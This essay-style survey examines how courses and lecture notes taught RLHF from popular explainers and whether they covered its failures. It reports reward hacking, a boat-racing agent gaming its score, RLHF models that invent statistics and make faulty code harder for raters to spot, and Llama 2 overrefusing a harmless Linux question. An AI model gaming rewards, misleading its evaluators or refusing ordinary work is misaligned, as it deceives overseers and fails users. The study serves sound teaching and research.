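*Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback*, a unit of BlueDot Impact's online course on AI alignment, assigns four resources and allows 2 hours and 20 minutes for them. The first is a video about the 2019 sign error that made a version of GPT-2 write obscene text, and the second is Hugging Face's post. The other two are Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, in which a language model evaluates answers against written principles, and the survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues.

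The video and the survey complement Hugging Face's post well. The video shows a memorable failure, which the post lacks, and the survey explains why reward hacking may be impossible to remove. But the reward model in the video had judged the text accurately, so only the survey covers overoptimization at any length. The survey and Anthropic's paper are both long, so few students could finish all the reading in the time allowed.

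Huyen's post is one of 13 optional resources. The others include the two OpenAI papers on copied summaries and falling ratings, and an article about the horrific content a Kenyan worker had to see while labelling data for ChatGPT. The paper by Gao and colleagues, which measured overoptimization, is on neither list.

A natural language processing class hosted on Angel Xuan Chang's website lists "HuggingFace Blog on RLHF" in its *Syllabus*. The same session also lists a textbook chapter, an introduction to reinforcement learning, the PPO paper, a Google paper on instruction tuning and the LIMA paper. Judging by their titles, none of these is about the failures of reward models, although the lecturer may have covered those failures in class.

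Other teachers assigned the research papers themselves. The University of Edinburgh's *FNLP* course requires the 2020 paper on summaries and the InstructGPT paper for its week on human values. A student who read all of the first paper would have seen that the ratings fell under heavy training and, in the appendix, that there were summaries ending in "pls halp".

### Credits and borrowed figures

Diyi Yang credited Lambert's Hugging Face post and an earlier Stanford lecture on the second slide of *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture for Stanford's course on human-centred language processing (CS329X). Yang used Hugging Face's three steps, beginning with pretraining, and made supervised fine-tuning optional. The slide on the KL penalty gives Hugging Face's reason for it, which is that the model might otherwise produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly. Yang also repeated two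 rumours about ChatGPT, labelled as such, that OpenAI had spent about ten times as much on annotation as before and had modified the training method.

Cho (2023) borrowed more in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, lecture notes for a course at the University of Southern California. The notes open with the shoggoth cartoon and reprint Hugging Face's figures for the reward model and the reinforcement learning step, Huyen's blocks of mathematics for the same two steps, and OpenAI's three-step diagram. Cho acknowledges having "heavily referenced" both posts, and recommends Huyen's for its humour, technical detail and many references, and Hugging Face's for its focus on the algorithm, its history and practical tools.

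Combining the two posts makes sense, because the Hugging Face post had no formula for the reward-model loss and Huyen's had no diagram showing the policy and the reference model side by side.

In 2024 Jonathan Zheng and Tarek Naous credited Lambert for the Hugging Face images in their slides on the KL penalty and the reinforcement learning loop. But their "3 Key Steps in RLHF" follow OpenAI's numbering, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, instead of Hugging Face's.

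Later credits are harder to trace. *Alignment*, an autumn 2025 lecture in a course numbered CSCI 5541, lists Lambert among five people whose slides it borrows, but doesn't specify which work. It also defines capability and alignment in nearly the same words as AssemblyAI's December 2022 post, but doesn't list that post in its opening credits. Krishna and Ma (2026) credit a slide on PPO to "Lambert, 2023" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a University of Washington lecture of 2 June 2026. Their reference list includes a 2023 paper by Lambert and two co-authors, so the credit may refer to that paper rather than the blog.

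In autumn 2023, a University of Wisconsin lecture also included a section, based on Goldberg's note, on why supervised fine-tuning isn't enough.

Teachers also borrowed heavily from one another. Yang's 2023 slides drew on CS224N, Stanford's general course on language processing. Krishna and Ma adapted slides by Yejin Choi and others, and Zheng and Naous took many of theirs from a Princeton course. A student could therefore learn Hugging Face's version of RLHF from a lecturer who had never read the post.

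### Whether lectures covered the failures

| Material | Date | Use of the explainers | Failures and limits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Undated | Hugging Face assigned, Huyen optional | Left to the other readings |
| Yang, for CS329X | April 2023 | Hugging Face credited | Reward hacking, invented facts, whose values count |
| Cho | October 2023 | Both credited, figures from both reused | Reward hacking, poor scores for unfamiliar text |
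| Zheng and Naous | 2024 | Images credited to Lambert | Cost and instability of PPO |
| *Alignment* | Autumn 2025 | Lambert credited, work not named | Badly specified rewards, answers that mislead raters |
| Krishna and Ma | June 2026 | "Lambert, 2023" credited | Reward hacking, bias towards length |

Most of these teachers at least named reward hacking, which only half of the explainers had mentioned in any form. Mu (2023) went further in *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the lecture that Yang credited alongside Hugging Face's post. Mu spent about six minutes of the early 2023 CS224N class on the method's limits, starting with OpenAI's boat-racing program. The program was supposed to win a race but was rewarded for its score, so it drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashing repeatedly and catching fire.

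Mu then showed the graph of falling ratings from OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. Mu explained that while the reward model's predictions keep rising, people's actual preferences "peak, and then they just crater". None of the ten explainers described this result as clearly.

Mu's one important mistake was telling the class that OpenAI had switched off the KL penalty in this experiment, and that the graph showed why the penalty was needed. OpenAI had in fact trained policies with penalties of different strengths, and the summaries got worse when the penalty was too weak. Students, like readers of Hugging Face or Huyen, would have come away believing that including a penalty is enough.

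The graph spread from course to course, as Hugging Face's figures had. McGill (2024) used a slide on reward-model overoptimization with the same wording. The graph was still in CS224N in 2026, when Yang's *Post-training* covered much the same points as Mu had. The part on limits hardly changed, although Mu had said the slides might look completely different the next time because many of the ideas could turn out to be bad.

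In 2026 Yang planned five of the 75 minutes for the limits of reinforcement learning and reward modelling, followed by 25 minutes on DPO. The slides correctly present DPO as a way to avoid the complexity of PPO. Because DPO comes straight after the graph, it could also look like a way to avoid overoptimization, although researchers had shown in 2024 that policies trained with DPO get worse in the same way. The slides also include the claim that open models "now almost all just use DPO". That was no longer true in 2026, when DeepSeek, Xiaomi and other developers of open models relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

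Yang added material on the people who provide the feedback. Yang writes on one slide that companies often get labels from low-paid workers overseas, and discusses on others how annotators' biases affect a model. In one example, Yang shows that preference tuning can have unintended effects, using a reward model's scores for the answer "I am from" followed by different country names.

A teacher can also describe RLHF's limits without mentioning that the reward may be wrong. Under the heading "Limitations", Zheng and Naous list PPO's instability, the debugging it needs and the cost of running several models at once. These are all difficulties in raising the reward score, and a team that solved them would still have to check whether the answers had improved.

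*Alignment* has the most worrying examples, from research by Wen and colleagues. After RLHF, a model invented statistics and chose quotations that sounded authoritative. It argued more consistently for wrong answers, and people found it harder to spot its faulty code. Unlike gibberish, these faults make a bad answer look better to the person judging. Ramponi and Lambert had written in 2023 about the underlying problem, which is that people find it hard to judge facts, but they had no experiment like this one.

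Krishna and Ma define reward hacking precisely, as exploiting errors in the reward model to get a high estimated reward. They also report that reward models often agree with human judgments only 65–75% of the time. However, they label the KL term in their training formula as a comparison between the "original model's generation and the sampled generation". Their next slide gives the correct calculation, token by token, for a single text. Readers could get the same misunderstanding from Hugging Face's 2022 figure, which showed both models writing an answer. The label may have come from that figure or been an independent mistake, but the error was still reaching students three and a half years later.

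### What students asked and wrote down

The available evidence of what readers learned consists of students' questions, one student's notes, and researchers' complaints about what their colleagues took for granted. This is less direct than testing readers before and after reading.

When Mu's class reached the three steps of InstructGPT, one student asked whether the reward model trains alongside the language model or before it. Mu answered that it trains first, and that developers check it and then freeze it. Another student asked where the answers that people judge come from. Mu explained that the language model generates them, and that a developer can repeat the second and third steps with new answers. Mu thought OpenAI had done this a few times for InstructGPT, but it had made little more than a single pass.

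A third student asked whether the supervised step was necessary. Mu wasn't sure anyone had tried skipping it. Two years later, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that it could be skipped, though the model was trained on checkable answers instead of human preferences. All three questions were about the connections between the boxes in OpenAI's diagram, which are the least explained part of it.

When Mu asked the class for weaknesses, a student suggested that the language model and the reward model might "over-fit to each other". Mu had given a hint about ten minutes earlier by mentioning that over-optimizing the reward model produces gibberish, but the student's suggestion also covered the case in which developers retrain both models in turn. A beginner with a clear picture of the two models could evidently work out much of the problem in one lecture.

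*Learning from Human Feedback* (Storch, 2023) contains the class scribe's notes from Yang's CS329X class of 17 April 2023 and uses only the lecture material. It describes two versions of RLHF, each with three steps. "Basic RLHF" collects comparisons, trains a reward model and then trains the policy with PPO, as in OpenAI's 2020 figure. "Modern RLHF" works "slightly different" and consists of pretraining, reward model training and reinforcement learning, as in Hugging Face's post.

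The different numbering in the diagrams misled Storch, who mistook two ways of counting the steps of one method for two methods. OpenAI's 2020 models had also gone through pretraining, and Hugging Face's second step also includes collecting comparisons. The lecture probably contributed to the mistake, because Yang showed the 2020 work under the heading "Early OpenAI Experiments with RLHF" and Hugging Face's steps as "Modern RLHF Overview".

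The notes reduce the third step to one sentence, in which the original model "is fine-tuned using the reward function". Yang had given the KL penalty its own slide and shown how it combines with the reward, but Storch's text never mentions it, so readers would not learn from the notes that anything restrains the policy.

Storch did keep reward hacking but changed the explanation. Yang's slide lists the unreliability of human preferences and the frequency of reward hacking in reinforcement learning as separate points. In the notes, the first causes the second: preferences are unreliable "and as such" reward hacking is common. This blames the labelers and leaves out faults that the reward model develops by itself, as Hugging Face's post had done.

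Storch's notes include the order of the steps and the reason for using people's judgments, but omit the explanation of how the reward and the penalty work together. They show which parts of the lecture were easiest to write down, but not what the rest of the class learned, and Storch may have understood more than the notes contain.

### What researchers took for granted

Some researchers thought that their colleagues, who had read the papers, had also become attached to the first version of RLHF. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RLHF Deciphered* that people's understanding of the method was "largely entangled with initial design choices that popularized the method". They thought that researchers kept improving the individual parts instead of asking whether those were the right parts, and that nobody could fully explain why RLHF worked.

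They show where the choices enter by treating the reward model as a guess about what people want. If φ stands for the reward model's parameters and D for the human feedback, then

P(φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) · P(φ)

The left side is how plausible a reward model is once the feedback is known. It depends on how well the reward model explains the feedback, P(D | φ), and how plausible it was beforehand, P(φ). To calculate P(D | φ), a developer has to assume something about how people's wishes lead to their choices. The Bradley–Terry formula is one such assumption. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added another, that people answer at random some of the time. This lowers the predicted share of people who choose the higher-scoring answer from 73% to 71% for a score gap of 1, and from nearly 100% to 95% for a gap of 10.

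Someone who learned the loss from Huyen's post would know the correct formula but might not realise that it contains an assumption about people. Chaudhari and colleagues identify two further assumptions, that a numerical reward can express what a user wants and that a neural network can approximate this reward. They ask readers to consider whether any of these could be relaxed. The three-step diagrams don't prompt that question, because a box labelled "reward model" looks like a component every system must have.

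This complaint is limited evidence about the explainers. Chaudhari and colleagues did not survey what researchers believed, and they blame the early design choices, not the blog posts. Anyone who had read only the InstructGPT paper could have formed the same habits. The habits also proved less lasting than Chaudhari and colleagues feared. Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, seven months after their paper, and its last stage of training used a checker in place of the reward model.

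In *The Alignment Ceiling*, first published in 2023, Lambert and Calandra criticise the more specific belief that a reward model that predicts people's choices well will lead to a policy that does well in separate tests. This is one of many assumptions, they write, that RLHF relies on about how its pieces fit together. They call its failure "objective mismatch", a term from work on robots and games, where a program may learn to predict its surroundings accurately and still do badly at its task because the remaining errors are the ones that affect the task.

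Their examples come from finished chatbots. Llama 2's chat model refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", treating a running program as a living creature. OpenAI acknowledged "cases of laziness" in a version of ChatGPT. In both cases, each stage of training could have gone well by its own measure. For example, the reward model might overvalue cautious phrases, and the policy would then learn to use them whether or not they helped anyone.

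Lambert and Calandra also argue that engineers make this worse by commonly treating a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. Engineers then use extra computing power to look for stable runs in which the reward keeps going up, which selects for runs that are good at raising the score. Lambert and Calandra suggest studying one connection at a time, for example by keeping the evaluation fixed while comparing different reward models.

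Lambert and Calandra criticise the belief that a good reward model should produce a good chatbot. A reader might infer something close to this from a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. But engineers may have brought the belief with them from work on games, where the score is the goal and a rising reward does mean better play. Lambert and Calandra's paper is a position paper, so it gives a well-informed opinion about common practice but does not measure how common the practice was.

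As the first author of Hugging Face's post, Lambert helped spread one of the best-known pictures of RLHF. Within about a year, he was arguing that people trusted the connections in such pictures too much. Even experts can get the details wrong. *The Alignment Ceiling* prints the reward-model loss with the two scores reversed, as log(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected)). For a chosen answer that scores 2 and a rejected one that scores 1, this gives 1.313 instead of 0.313, and reducing it would teach the reward model to prefer the rejected answer.

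### The case for a simple first picture

Teachers have good reason to begin with a simplified account, because RLHF involves several models, two kinds of training and terms from two fields, and a beginner who meets all of this at once may give up. Even Thakur, who later wrote the Weights & Biases explainer, found the 2017 paper confusing. Cho left the details of PPO's updates out of the USC notes and referred interested students to the original paper.

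Lambert's textbook takes the same approach. Its third chapter, Manning's *Training Overview*, offers a "cursory overview" before the details. An experienced teacher chose this order, but that doesn't show that students learn more from it. The overview describes the goal from the start as optimising "a proxy reward for human preferences", with a term that limits how far the model can move, so readers can learn from even a simple introduction that the reward is only a stand-in.

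Cho's notes are the best evidence that a reader could start from the posts and reach a sounder understanding. Cho explains that Meta retrained its reward models in every round for Llama 2 because a reward model cannot reliably score answers unlike those it has seen. Neither Hugging Face nor AssemblyAI had given a reason for repeating the steps. Cho also introduces Hugging Face's figure with the two generated texts by correctly writing that the original model receives the output of the model in training. The notes add that developers usually choose a reward model smaller than the policy, whereas Huyen had recommended one at least as powerful.

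Cho admits to looking for a clear explanation of why RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning and not finding one. The notes then give Goldberg's three arguments, as Huyen had, but add that the argument from diversity is unconvincing in practice, a doubt that Goldberg had raised and Huyen had left out. Cho kept one of Huyen's errors, the statement that training maximises the difference between the two scores.

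Cho had six months longer than Storch and was writing for students, so comparing their notes is not a fair test of the posts. The notes differ most in their sources. Storch worked from a single lecture, while Cho compared several explainers and read the Llama 2 paper and Goldberg's original note.
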